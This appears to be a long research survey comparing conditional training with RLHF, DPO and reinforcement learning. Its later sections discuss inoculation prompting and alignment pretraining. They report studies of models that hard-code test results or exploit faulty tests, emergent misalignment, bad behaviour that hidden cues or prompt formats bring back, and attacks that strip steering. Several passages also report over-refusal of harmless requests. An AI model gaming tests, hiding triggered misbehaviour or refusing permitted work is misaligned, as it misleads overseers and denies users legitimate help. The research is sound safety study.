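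NVIDIA developed SteerLM, a fine-tuning method that trains a model on answers labelled with attribute scores, and released several chat models trained that way in 2023. In 2024 it instead aligned Nemotron-4 340B, its largest model that year, with direct preference optimization and its own variant of that method. It trained Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct later that year with reinforcement learning, which it used again for its 2025 reasoning models. NVIDIA kept using the attribute ratings, but to train its reward models. Its own comparison had found little difference between SteerLM and PPO, so poor results alone don't explain the change.

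### Preference training without a reinforcement learning loop

RLHF was the usual last stage of training for the leading chat models of 2023, including Google's first Gemini models. On questions about images, raters preferred a Gemini Pro model trained with RLHF to one trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, by 0.22 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed in 2023, gets rid of both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, rearranged to give the reward:

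$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

A reward model learns only from the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term with Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. This means that the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the reward, and a developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons:

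$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

Here y_w is the answer the rater preferred and y_l is the other one. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving that of the other. The bracket rises to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. To predict the rater's choice with 73% confidence, the policy has to multiply the odds between the two answers by about 22,000, which it can do by making each token of a 100-token preferred answer about 10% more likely.

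Like conditional training, DPO works on a fixed dataset, needs no sampling during training and has a simple loss. But it uses no labels, and it lowers the probability of rejected answers instead of training the model to predict them after a label that marks them as bad. The resulting model is therefore not a predictor of its training text. DPO gave developers who wanted something simpler than RLHF an alternative to SteerLM that didn't require turning comparisons into labels or choosing a cut-off for "good".

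Meta chose DPO for Llama 3 in 2024. Its technical report describes reinforcement learning algorithms as less stable and harder to scale. Meta had also tried PPO, and found that DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Over six rounds of post-training, Meta collected new comparisons of answers from its latest models rather than relying on a fixed dataset.

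### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI reported that performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more computation spent on each answer.

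In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek described how it had trained a base model with GRPO on problems whose answers a program could check, without any supervised fine-tuning first. The score of the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the AIME 2024 math competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. DeepSeek said it avoided a learned reward model for this stage because the policy might exploit it during large-scale training, and because retraining the reward model would take extra resources.

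In mathematics and programming, automatic answer checking removed one of the main objections to reinforcement learning. The argument for conditioning had rested largely on the danger of optimizing against a flawed reward model. A model can still guess the right number or reach it through bad reasoning, but a program that compares the final answer with the correct one is much harder to exploit than a reward model trained on human preferences.

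DeepSeek's full R1 recipe also included a step close to conditional training. After a period of reinforcement learning, the team sampled answers from the model, kept the good ones and trained the base model on them with the ordinary prediction loss. It then applied reinforcement learning again. The supervised step trains the base model to imitate the sampled answers conditioned on their passing a filter, but the text needs no labels because the rejected answers have been removed.

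Reinforcement learning has since taken up more of the training budget. Google reported giving it more compute for Gemini 2.5, focusing on checkable rewards and rewards from models that grade answers, which it said helped the model learn from tasks that involve several steps and tools. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that post-training for its V3.2 model used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also describes training with reinforcement learning. Google's summary of Gemini's training data (2026) lists reinforcement learning data and human-preference data as parts of post-training.

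### What developers have said about their choice

No leading developer seems to have published a direct explanation for choosing reinforcement learning over conditional training. Meta explained why it preferred DPO to PPO, and DeepSeek explained why it preferred a rule-based check to a reward model. Google described the benefits of its feedback loop without saying what else it had considered.

Outsiders have offered cost, inflexible labels and slow experiments as explanations. These are inferences, and most apply only to labels in pretraining. SteerLM's developer also switched to other methods, even though SteerLM put its labels in the fine-tuning data, where relabelling is cheap and a new experiment takes days instead of months.

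### The cost of labelling

Korbak and colleagues argued that scoring the pretraining data takes little compute compared with pretraining itself, because the scorer can be much smaller than the language model and can run at very low numerical precision. In *Steerable by Design*, however, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a separate input for hundreds of labels, and estimated that labelling enough text for a single pass would take around 50% of the compute of the pretraining run.

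Both can be right, because the added compute depends on the scorer's size relative to the language model's. As a rule of thumb, processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Scoring every token once with a scorer of S parameters therefore increases the compute needed to train a language model of N parameters by a fraction of about S/(3N). The table gives this fraction for the model sizes in the two experiments and for two hypothetical cases.

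| Case | Scorer | Model in training | Added compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues, toxicity | 124 million | 124 million | 33% |
| Castillo and colleagues | 4 billion | 3 billion | 44% |
| Frontier model, small scorer | 4 billion | 300 billion | 0.4% |
| Frontier model, large scorer | 70 billion | 300 billion | 8% |

The rule only roughly matches Castillo and colleagues' estimate, because they ran only part of their 4-billion-parameter labelling model but had other processing to do. The rule also shows that when Korbak and colleagues described scoring as taking little compute, they were forecasting for larger models. In their own toxicity experiment, the scorer was as large as the model it labelled data for.

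The compute needed for labelling can affect the finished model. Castillo and colleagues labelled about 54 billion tokens and trained on them almost ten times, which kept labelling to 5–10% of their compute budget. Their model scored 35.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while a fine-tuned Pythia model of similar size scored 38.6%. They attribute the slightly weaker benchmark results to the repeated data.

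But cost is a weak explanation for frontier developers' choices. A small classifier can detect insults or private addresses, and Google labelled only a fraction of PaLM 2's data. Labels for truth or helpfulness might need a much larger judge model, but even the 8% in the last row is less than the share DeepSeek reported spending on post-training.

### Choosing the labels in advance

Castillo and colleagues see a bigger problem in having to choose the labels before pretraining, because a developer who later wants to control something else has to restart training from the beginning. Korbak argued for combining methods for a related reason, which is that people never have complete information about their preferences and learn much of what they want by testing models that are already partly aligned.

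Google learned by testing Gemini 2.0 that its balance between safety and helpfulness was wrong, so nobody could have labelled the right balance into the model's pretraining data. The Gemini 2.0 models were substantially safer than Gemini 1.5 but refused many harmless requests, and Google changed the balance for Gemini 2.5. In Google's automated tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash was 13.2% worse than Gemini 1.5 Flash at being helpful and following instructions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was 13.6% better than 1.5 Flash. In English text, 2.0 Flash produced 12.7% fewer policy violations than 1.5 Flash, and 2.5 Flash produced 8.2% fewer.

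Post-training makes it easier to correct a model's behavior. Part of the reward for Gemini 2.5 came from a critic, a language model that grades answers by written rules. Google notes that developers can revise these rules without collecting new human ratings. In its earlier Gemini report, Google also says that harmful requests change constantly and that it is hard to respond to new ones quickly.

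Still, labels can be useful without covering every preference. What counts as an insult or a home address changes slowly, and a developer can address other preferences in post-training. Castillo and colleagues also reduced the problem by using 844 labels that describe many aspects of a text, which users can combine for purposes nobody planned, but this requires the expensive labelling.

Slow experiments are a similar obstacle. A reader of the 2023 results thought that labelling a whole corpus and training from scratch would be much harder than fine-tuning. The reader suggested developing the scorer through fine-tuning first, then using it to label the data for a final pretraining run. Frontier developers pretrain new models regularly, so they have had chances to do this, but only Google seems to have reported doing so.

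### Getting the most from feedback

Korbak and colleagues themselves did not expect labels in pretraining to use human feedback as efficiently as RLHF. The difference in efficiency probably comes from which text gets scored. Very few web pages consist of an assistant answering a request, so most labels on web text teach the model little about the situations users will put it in. In RLHF, every score goes to an answer of the kind the finished model will have to give. The number of human ratings need not differ, since a reward model trained on the same comparisons could label the pretraining data.

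This explanation is plausible, but no experiment described here has given both methods the same amount of feedback and compared the resulting assistants. The pretraining experiments scored simple properties automatically, so feedback was almost unlimited. Fine-tuning on labelled answers avoids most of the problem, because all its text comes from the right kind of situation.

### The limit set by the data

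In its 2023 report on Llama 2, Meta gave one reason for using RLHF that bears directly on conditional training. Many of its researchers had at first preferred supervised training on written answers because it gives the model more information per example. But annotators vary widely in writing ability, and a model trained to imitate them learns the bad answers too and is limited by the best writers among them. People can often recognize the better of two answers when they could not have written either, and Meta credited RLHF with much of the model's ability to write better than its annotators.

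Labels let a model separate good answers from bad ones, but they don't supply answers better than the best in the data. R1-Zero shows how much a developer can gain by going beyond those answers. DeepSeek didn't need worked solutions at the level the model eventually reached, only problems with known answers and a starting model that sometimes solved them.

But DeepSeek also found that training a small model to predict a stronger model's text worked much better than reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning. The same base model scored 72.6% after supervised learning alone on answers written by R1.

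The data limit therefore matters most at the frontier. A developer with access to a stronger model can copy its answers, with or without labels, but one that already has the strongest model needs a way, such as reinforcement learning, to produce better answers than any it can collect.

### Training on the model's own outputs

Two studies examined why fresh outputs help. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared fine-tuning methods on simple choice problems, language tasks with artificial rewards for answer length, and ordinary preference data. Fresh outputs mattered most when the starting model rarely gave high-reward answers, but a fixed dataset was often enough when such answers were already common.

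They also found that lowering the probability of bad answers helped, even on fixed data. Both techniques move probability quickly onto one kind of good answer, while raising the likelihood of good examples spreads it more slowly over all of them. Conditional training is one of the slower methods, because training on an answer labeled "bad" makes it more likely after that label but doesn't directly make it less likely after "good". Shenfeld and colleagues saw no benefit from lowering the probability of bad answers, but the findings don't conflict, because they measured forgetting rather than how well a model learns the new task.

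In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examined why RLHF usually works better than training directly on preference comparisons. A reward model contains no information about preferences beyond the comparisons it learned from, and a policy's own samples add none, so direct training should work at least as well.

One explanation for reinforcement learning's advantage over direct training is that judging an answer is often easier than writing one, just as checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving it. A simple judge can be learned accurately from a limited number of comparisons, and reinforcement learning then needs to consider only policies that do well according to that judge. Direct training has to use the same limited data to find a good policy among all possible ones.

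They tested this on summaries of forum posts. DPO with fresh samples, scored by a reward model trained on the original comparisons, did better than DPO on the comparisons alone. When they limited the summaries to two words, which makes writing a summary about as easy as judging one, the advantage disappeared, as the explanation predicts.

Conditional training on a fixed dataset is a form of direct training, so it should have the same disadvantage on difficult tasks. A model might learn to recognize a correct proof from 10,000 labelled answers but need far more to learn to write one. This would explain why fixed labels helped much more with reducing toxicity than with mathematics in the earlier experiments, since writing a polite sentence is hardly more difficult than recognizing one.

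Of the proposed explanations, the advantage of practice over fixed data has the best experimental support, but it does not explain why developers chose reinforcement learning over labels, because a model can also practise with labels, as in Quark and the feedback-conditional policy. Developers who were already sampling and scoring fresh answers may have had little to gain from labels. They would have had to train on the bad answers as well, keep a label in every prompt and guard against users who asked for bad answers. This is an inference from the published results, since no developer has said so.

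### π\*0.6: conditioning in robotics

Robotics developers have had stronger reasons to use labels. In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced π\*0.6, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The company conditioned the model on advantage so that it could improve through practice on real tasks.

The team first trained a value function to estimate how many steps remain before the robot finishes a task. Each step costs one point and failure costs many more, so the value V of a situation is roughly minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action at step t is

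$$A_t = \underbrace{(r_t + \cdots + r_{t+N-1})}_{\text{rewards over } N \text{ steps}} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where o is what the robot observes. Suppose that the value function expects 60 more steps. Ten steps later, after a neat fold, it expects 40. The advantage is −10 − 40 + 60 = +10, because the robot has progressed faster than expected. If it had dropped the shirt and the estimate had risen to 65, the advantage would be −15.

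A program compares each advantage with a threshold for the task and adds the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input. The model learns to predict the recorded movements given that text, and at run time it always receives "Advantage: positive". The training data include human demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by people who took over the controls when something went wrong. The corrections always count as positive. After each round of practice, the team updates the value function, relabels the data and retrains the model.

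Conditioning on advantage avoids several weaknesses of the decision transformer. A good movement in a failed attempt can still get a positive label, and the value function can connect the useful parts of different attempts. An unusually lucky outcome also has less influence because the value estimated after N steps is an average over many attempts, though luck within those steps still affects the label.

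Physical Intelligence tested the method on folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso with a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, learning from practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. On a laundry task, conditioning also outperformed advantage-weighted regression and a version of PPO. But the methods had to learn from data collected in large batches, and PPO is designed for a steady supply of fresh attempts, so the result is weak evidence of how PPO would perform with unlimited practice.

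The model's design and training data largely explain why Physical Intelligence used conditional training for π\*0.6. PPO requires the probability that the policy assigned to the action it took. A language model calculates this for every token, but π\*0.6 generates movements by gradually refining random noise, which makes the probability of the result hard to calculate. Conditional training needs only the model's usual prediction loss. Physical Intelligence also wanted to use all kinds of data, including demonstrations and attempts by older versions of the model, and conditional training can easily do this by labeling the examples.

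Practice also takes far more time and human effort for a robot. A language model can write thousands of answers to a mathematics problem in minutes, and a program can check them all. A robot has to fold each shirt in real time, and someone may have to step in when it fails. Reusing old attempts is therefore much more useful to Physical Intelligence than to a developer of language models. The company still describes its method as reinforcement learning. The method keeps most of the parts of reinforcement learning, including a learned value function and repeated rounds of practice, and conditioning on the label replaces only the step that updates the policy.

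## 2025–2026: Labelling unwanted text so that a model learns from it without adopting it

From 2025, several teams used labels alongside post-training rather than as a replacement for it. They wanted a model to learn what is useful in unwanted text without imitating it afterwards. Deleting the text can also remove useful knowledge, and in reinforcement learning the model keeps producing new unwanted examples.

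### Warning tags in pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text that a classifier had scored from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). A language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to explain the danger or the history behind their content. It turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into articles with a moral lesson.

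The team also tagged unsafe text with a program that inserted a warning token at random positions until these tokens made up about 5% of the sequence. Safe text never contains the token, so a perfect predictor would give it a probability of about 0.05 times the chance that the passage is unsafe. A predicted probability of 2% would therefore mean a 40% chance that the passage is unsafe.

The model can then detect unwanted text itself. As it writes, a search procedure tracks several possible continuations and checks how likely the warning token is after each. The procedure discards the half where that probability is highest and keeps the most likely text among the rest. Korbak and colleagues had instead put a "good" token in front of the text they wanted.

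After safety fine-tuning, models with and without these changes refused nearly all harmful requests. They differed once the team trained them further on GSM8K, a set of harmless grade-school math problems. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this further training. From the third row on, each row adds one kind of data to the row above.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
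|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly easier to misuse, perhaps because it had never learned to recognize harmful text. The tags removed more than half of the failures that remained after rewriting. But the tagged models also saw some tagged examples during fine-tuning, so this reduction is not purely an effect of pretraining.

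When Maini and colleagues used the tags only in fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded, and they conclude that tags have to be present from pretraining. However, the model with late tags seems to have been pretrained on raw web text, so it also lacked the rewritten data. Late tags lowered the success rate by about 9 percentage points from that model's starting point, and early tags lowered it by about 12 from theirs. Early tagging still looks better, especially as a proportion of the starting rate, but by less than the final rates of 30% with late tags and 8% with early tags suggest.

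The final model may also refuse too much. Maini and colleagues did not find this problem on a set of harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, later found that the model refused 33.2% of harmless prompts in their tests, compared with 14% to 17% for models they trained themselves. Fine-tuning it on their own data lowered the refusal rate to 17.3%, but more attacks then succeeded.

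### Hundreds of labels in a separate channel

A control token in the text has to compete with the rest of the text. In the 2023 experiments, a list of made-up email addresses could outweigh the "good" token. Castillo and colleagues describe the general problem with this formula:

$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_f P(\text{next token} \mid \text{text}, f)\, P(f \mid \text{text})$$

Here f is a property of the upcoming text, such as being a Reddit post. An ordinary model must infer f from the text so far, so whoever writes the prompt influences the inference. If the model receives f as an input, the last factor drops out. A control token also supplies f, but it is in the same text that an attacker can add to. Castillo and colleagues therefore gave the labels their own encoder, a second network that the text-writing network can read from but not write to.

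They also replaced the two tokens with hundreds of features, which they found using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 65,536 features, taken from Google's Gemma 3. They kept 16,261 that were clear and neither too rare nor too common, merged similar ones and selected 844 groups for a model with 3 billion parameters. A model with 400 million parameters used 2,074 groups.

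Each segment of about 256 tokens has a label that marks some features as present, marks others as absent and omits the rest. The model learns to predict the segment given this label and the preceding text. The team also spliced segments together so that earlier text was less useful for predicting what came next, which encouraged the model to rely more on the labels.

A second training loss teaches the model to forecast the features of the next segment. In use, the model normally conditions on its own forecast, so nobody has to label every segment by hand. Users change its behaviour by blending that forecast with the features they want, which they can specify with examples of the wanted text or a one-sentence description. Matching the sentence directly to the feature descriptions produced settings that barely resembled those fitted from examples, with a similarity of 0.03. A small learned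 correction raised the similarity to 0.41.

The team tested the channel by asking for a concept to appear in replies to unrelated instructions. Automated attackers then added text to the instruction to make the concept disappear from an otherwise usable reply. Against the first attacker, the new model kept 92% of its steering strength when the team set the features from examples, and 88% when the team set them from a description. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, two ordinary models that received the request in their prompts, kept 26% and 19%.

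Those two comparisons don't separate the effect of the channel from the effect of training a model to follow steering requests. For a fairer test, the team fine-tuned Pythia, an open model of similar size and pretraining, on the same steered conversations. One version received the request as an instruction and the other as a SteerLM-style list of features.

| Method | Strength kept, first attacker | Concepts removed, trained attacker | Strength kept, attacker with the model's gradients |
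|---|---|---|---|
| Castillo and colleagues, separate channel | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| Pythia, instruction in the prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33–42% |
| Pythia, features in the prompt | 73% | 11 of 33 | 33–42% |

Fine-tuning an ordinary model to follow instructions closed most of the gap against the weakest attacker, and the separate channel had a clear advantage only against stronger ones. The 400-million-parameter model gives the best evidence that the design itself helps, because the team compared it with an ordinary model of nearly the same size trained on the same data. After each attack, the 400-million-parameter model scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2 for the requested concept, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

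An attacker who can write directly into the network's internal activity still removes most of the steering. The text might also influence the model's forecast of its own features, although Castillo and colleagues expect this would require access to the weights. These tests also did not measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, which is different from keeping a concept in a reply.

Besides having a lower MMLU score, the 3-billion-parameter model scored below the plain fine-tuned Pythia on easy science questions (55.0% against 59.6%) and programming problems (14.0% against 15.2%), but one point above it on harder science questions. The model's post-training was entirely supervised. Reinforcement learning might teach it to rely less on the channel if ignoring the channel earned more reward, but no experiment has tested this.

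### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting labels fine-tuning data with ordinary sentences. Developers take training examples that show an unwanted behaviour, add an instruction that requests it, and leave the instruction out when they use the model. Two teams found the method independently in 2025 and settled on the same name.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset in which every answer to a mathematics question was in Spanish and in capital letters. During training, they included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they then removed the instruction, the model answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. When they trained with an instruction about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

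Their more practical tests concerned emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start to express hostility towards people. Telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated the broad misbehaviour for three datasets. The models kept the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, even without the instruction.

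Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to stop a model from adopting the narrow behaviour shown in its training data. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen 2 7B on programming answers that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its result. An instruction in the training prompts asked for code that would pass that test and fail on other inputs. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, even though every training answer was hard-coded. It had apparently learned from these answers to follow the format and write valid Python. The method also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

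The inoculation instruction resembles the "bad" token of conditional training, but the model doesn't have to learn its meaning during training. Wichers and colleagues point out that conditional training needs labels that separate wanted from unwanted answers, while inoculation needs only a description of what is wrong with the data. However, the model never trains on a "good" label. Developers rely on it to behave well when the instruction is absent, though the training data may contain no examples of this.

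*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) keeps more of the original idea. It proposes labelling examples by how someone evaluated them, so that weak feedback can still teach a model how to behave under stronger oversight. Its two experiments are small and meant only as initial evidence.

### Why a request for bad behaviour can reduce it

The explanation that Tan and colleagues propose is that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising. Training changes a model less when it already expects the answer. Consider a simplified model that chooses between English and Spanish using one adjustable score. Training on a Spanish answer raises that score in proportion to

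$$1 - P(\text{Spanish} \mid \text{prompt})$$

If the model gives Spanish a probability of 0.01 without the instruction, the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the push is 0.05, about a twentieth as large. The capitals are still unexpected, so the model learns them.

The instruction's wording matters, as this account predicts. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction about insecure code worked, while a similar one that didn't mention the flaw had no effect. After they taught a model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish, the instruction "You are Bob" inoculated it against Spanish. A matching test with Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect.

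Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction produced the bad behaviour before training, then how well it protected against that behaviour. The two were correlated in four of five cases, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the base model didn't follow any of the instructions, so they could not be ranked this way, yet some still protected against the behaviour. This suggests that lower surprise is only part of the explanation.

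The method can also be fragile. One instruction protected against flattery by telling the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct. Replacing "behave" with "respond" made it much less effective. Preliminary results suggested that longer training weakens the protection, possibly because the model stops interpreting the instruction as it first did. Two of six models also became more willing to misbehave when someone asked them to.

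### Anthropic's use in reinforcement learning

Both papers tested only supervised fine-tuning. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues tried inoculation in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, where models can learn to exploit faulty tests. They told the model in the prompt that such exploits were acceptable, and kept that prompt both when the model generated its attempts and when it trained on them. The model could still earn reward by cheating, but training was less likely to link cheating with being a bad assistant in general.

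*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Anthropic team found inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic began using the technique to train Claude. These figures measure the wider misbehaviour that follows from cheating, not the cheating itself. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites later work in which inoculation only partly protected against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It also reports that Anthropic used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

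The same Anthropic study showed why developers might want something besides ordinary safety training. After a model had learned to cheat, RLHF removed its misbehaviour in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of the misbehaviour remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

Inoculation worked less well when the Anthropic team rewrote finished episodes to include the permission and then fine-tuned a model on them. The model still misbehaved, especially when acting as an agent. This version of inoculation is the closest to conditional training on a fixed dataset.

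### Bad behaviour behind contextual cues

In one sense, inoculation makes the bad behaviour depend on an instruction. After *Countdown-Code* (2026) applied it to two Qwen models, the models exploited a loophole nearly every time with the training instruction and almost never without it. That would be a good result if nothing in ordinary use resembled the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether this holds.

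GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction later gave misaligned answers when the prompt described them as direct and honest, or as "maximally truth-seeking". The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on a version trained on secure code.

A second dataset contained 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Without inoculation, models trained on it called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers to prompts in the same distinctive format. When training included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most models almost never did so unless later prompts also included it, in which case the rate was close to 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also often triggered the behaviour, so the models had apparently learned to respond to the words more than to their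 meaning. A different inoculation instruction worked much better, and only prompts very close to it brought the behaviour back.

Labels in general have this weakness, because training with a label doesn't specify which other inputs the model will treat as equivalent to the label. A developer who tests only ordinary prompts can't know how far the label's effect extends.

The problem can arise without a deliberate label when the format of the training data acts as one. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% conversations with a helpful assistant. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, a format that resembled the code examples. In models trained on insecure code alone, further training on 10,000 helpful conversations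 greatly reduced the effect but did not remove it.

Anthropic's results may be better because its models learned from their own attempts and reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues imitated both conditions with supervised training. They inoculated models against giving obviously false answers to trivia questions, then tested how often the instruction used in training produced broader misbehaviour. For GPT-4.1, the rate was 21.6% after training on another model's answers and 11.6% after training on its own, which also stopped related prompts from triggering misbehaviour. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind the training answers lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on their own outputs helped some models but not Qwen3-32B.

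These experiments support Anthropic's choice to inoculate during reinforcement learning, but they approximate only parts of that training. They don't show how often Claude models misbehave when a user happens to write something similar to the training prompt.

### Labels that users cannot type

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds examples without the unwanted behaviour under other prompts, including prompts that state the opposite of the inoculation. This teaches the model which inputs should not trigger the behaviour. Users may still trigger it by typing the original instruction.

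Africa and Holmes replaced the sentence with a new token. They first taught a frozen model what the token meant, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the bad trait. They then used the token as the label in fine-tuning, together with clean examples, and deleted it before release. They tested this on three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, using datasets of reckless advice about sports, finance and medicine, along with a set of odd artistic tastes.

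Models trained with an English label and clean examples gave misaligned answers between 12% and 32% of the time when someone typed that label. With the new token, the rate was at most 8%, and Qwen's rate on sports advice fell from 32% to 0.1%. The protection failed against flattery and harassment, and one of the models lost part of a useful trait that the training data were supposed to teach. Attackers with the weights could recover much of the bad behaviour in two of the three models.

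Africa and Holmes conclude that the method, like the "bad" token, hides the behaviour instead of deleting it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a "quarantine" token earlier in training, and they note that related cues in the text can reactivate what that token was meant to contain.

A label can also be harmless when users discover it, depending on what the model learns to do after it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) used a marker token to separate hazardous knowledge from the rest. Without the marker, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 86.3% of hazardous biology questions and scored 89.2% on general non-science questions. Adding the marker to the hazardous questions raised the refusal rate to 88.8%.

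### Adding good text without labels

Tice and colleagues instead added examples of good behaviour to the pretraining data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. In one version, about 1% of the text consisted of generated articles, stories and lectures about AI systems that considered a harmful action and chose a better one. The team then asked each model to choose between an acceptable and a misaligned action in situations such as designing its own successor.

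| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% |

The team had generated thousands of documents for each question in this test, so the last result could have come from the model learning those specific situations. But the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions with no matching documents. The questions offered only two choices, so they are a limited guide to what a model would do in a long task.

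Filtering helped here but hurt slightly in the experiments of Maini and colleagues. The two filters removed different kinds of text. A model doesn't need stories about malicious AI to predict how an AI assistant behaves, but it may need to train on some harmful text to recognize a harmful request. In both studies, adding suitable text worked much better than removing text.

Minder and colleagues used a language model to write short first-person reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents, guided by a written list of values, and placed a special assistant token before each reflection. The model being trained learned about the world from the documents and learned what the assistant would think about them from the reflections. Half of the annotated text was harmless, so that the assistant didn't appear only beside harmful material. The reflections added only 0.55% to the training tokens.

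Minder and colleagues compared models trained on the reflections throughout pretraining with models trained on them only near the end. Early exposure reduced risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas by about 4 percentage points more than late exposure for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and by 19 points more for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on five times as much text. Late exposure worked at least as well for resisting attempts to elicit harmful answers. Timing mattered less in the experiments of Tice and colleagues, where adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training gave nearly the same result after post-training, 15.2% misaligned choices compared with 13.2%.

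### What survives later training

The effect of added text can survive supervised post-training and DPO. Tice and colleagues applied the same post-training to all their models. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on added documents about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline model. The model with added documents scored about four points lower on average across seven ability tests, or two points lower if the documents were added only near the end of pretraining. The documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment when the team later trained them on narrow bad behaviour. Inoculation is the better-supported method for that problem.

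In experiments by Minder and colleagues, the early reflections reduced risky choices when the fine-tuning answers expressed the same character and values, but most of that benefit disappeared with ordinary answers from existing datasets. Some of what the model had learned only in pretraining did carry over. When the team removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular value from the list, the model still cited that value 21% as often as it would have otherwise, while a model without the reflections never cited it.

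Further training on chemistry texts weakened every model's values, though models that had seen reflections early in training stayed ahead of the others. Resistance to harmful requests was less durable, and on one set the share of requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, whether or not a model had seen the reflections. Mixing in safety examples equal to 5% of the chemistry data brought the share back to about 2%. This fits how frontier developers already train, since they can repeat safety data during later stages.

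No model trained with any of the four pretraining methods, with or without labels, has gone through the kind of reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Minder and colleagues note that some developers now use about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and that reinforcement learning can erode earlier alignment. They leave open whether their assistant character would remain after such training.
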